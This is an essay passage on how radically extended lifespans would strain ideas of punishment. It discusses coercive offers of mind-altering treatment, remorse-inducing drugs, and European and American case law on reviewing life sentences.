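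Consent can be valid even when a person has only one attractive choice. A patient with appendicitis has little alternative to surgery, but he can still agree to it. A mugger who says "your money or your life" also offers a choice, but it is coercion because the victim has a right to keep both. Whether a prison is coercing a prisoner therefore depends on whether he has a right to leave. If he is ten years into a 30-year sentence that he deserves, early release is a genuine offer. If he is in his 300th year, and any reasonable punishment ended centuries ago, the state is coercing him by demanding his mind in return for freedom it already owes him.

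Under the quarantine model, the same question depends on how dangerous the prisoner is. A state may hold an infectious patient who refuses medicine, but only if nothing milder would protect other people. For a prisoner, electronic monitoring might be enough. In an interview excerpted by Gizmodo Australia, Roache describes ankle bracelets that let offenders go to work but enforce a curfew. An AI that could stop a prisoner from hurting anybody would be far more effective. Many prisoners would probably prefer being watched to having their desires changed, although others might hate being watched for centuries.

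What the treatment changes also matters. Better self-control would let a man do what he already wants to do, and many violent people wish they had more of it. A drug that made him admire the government would be harder to defend, because it would change his values. Roache cites Robert Heath, an American psychiatrist who put electrodes in patients' brains and published a paper in 1972 on "curing" a homosexual man. If patients later say they are glad they were treated, that is weak evidence that the treatment was justified, because the treatment itself may have made them glad.

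Roache imagines a drug that would make a criminal feel intense empathy for his victim and remorse for what he did. He could take it instead of spending decades in prison, and it might be unpleasant enough to satisfy a retributivist. Roache isn't certain that it would be more humane than prison. Some retributivists would say that remorse caused by a drug doesn't count, since they want the criminal himself to understand what he did.

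Such a drug would also pose practical difficulties. A reader of the LessWrong post doubted that people would keep taking it, since many patients don't finish a course of antibiotics and some people with schizophrenia stop their medication because of how it makes them feel. Another reader suggested a single treatment, like the focused ultrasound that doctors are testing for Parkinson's disease. That would avoid missed doses, but a prisoner who regretted the treatment might not be able to reverse it.

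### The right to a review

The European Court of Human Rights has already considered whether a state may lock someone up for ever. In *Vinter v. United Kingdom* (2013), three British prisoners complained that they had no hope of release. The court's *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013) reports that they won by 16 votes to one. A country can still impose a life sentence, but somebody must be able to review it and decide whether there is still a good reason to hold the prisoner. The judges added that the ruling didn't mean the prisoners would get out soon.

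Their reasoning fits life extension well, though they had ordinary lifespans in mind. The balance between punishment, deterrence, protection and reform can change during a sentence, and without a review the punishment grows with time: "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence".

The European Court of Human Rights has since ruled on how long a prisoner can be made to wait for a first review, and its *Case of Antonov v. Estonia* (2026) describes the main decisions. In 2011 the judges accepted a Hungarian rule that allowed a first review after 40 years, partly because the prisoner would be 75 by then and could expect to live longer. In 2016 they refused to follow that reasoning and held that 40 years was too long. They now look for a first review within about 25 years, though they accepted 26 in a French case.

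That change could matter a great deal if people live to 1,000. Under the 2011 reasoning, a government might have postponed the first review for 900 years and argued that the prisoner would still be alive for it. A limit of about 25 years doesn't grow with life expectancy.

Andrei Antonov had been in prison since 1994 and was serving a life sentence. In 2021 an Estonian court convicted him of injuring another prisoner. This restarted his 25-year wait for a first review of his sentence, moving the review to 2046, half a century after the sentence began. In April 2026 the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his rights. It objected that the wait restarted automatically, however minor the new crime and however long the prisoner had already served. A prisoner who lived for centuries would need this protection even more, because he would have many more chances to reoffend.

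A review doesn't guarantee release. The Court lets states hold prisoners for as long as they remain dangerous, and it counts punishment as a legitimate reason for detention. A review board could decide every few years, for centuries, that a murderer hadn't been punished enough. But it would still have to consider whether he had changed and whether new treatments had made him safe.

In *Can states throw away the key?*, Sirota and Baldwin (2026) disagree with the Court and criticise its treatment of victims, atonement and human dignity. They note that Canada's Supreme Court takes a similar view to the European judges, but they prefer the approach of New Zealand's High Court, which has held that a sentence with no prospect of release isn't cruel or degrading. They argue that such sentences don't always violate human rights, not that states should impose them. Their argument concerns sentences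 that last for decades, and it would be much harder to make about one that lasted 900 years.

American courts offer life prisoners less. The Supreme Court has limited life without parole for people who committed their crimes as juveniles, but it rarely interferes with long sentences for adults. In *Ewing v. California*, which Alstott and colleagues discuss, it upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs. An adult serving life without parole usually has to rely on a governor or the president to shorten his sentence, though a cure for ageing would give him time to petition many more of them.
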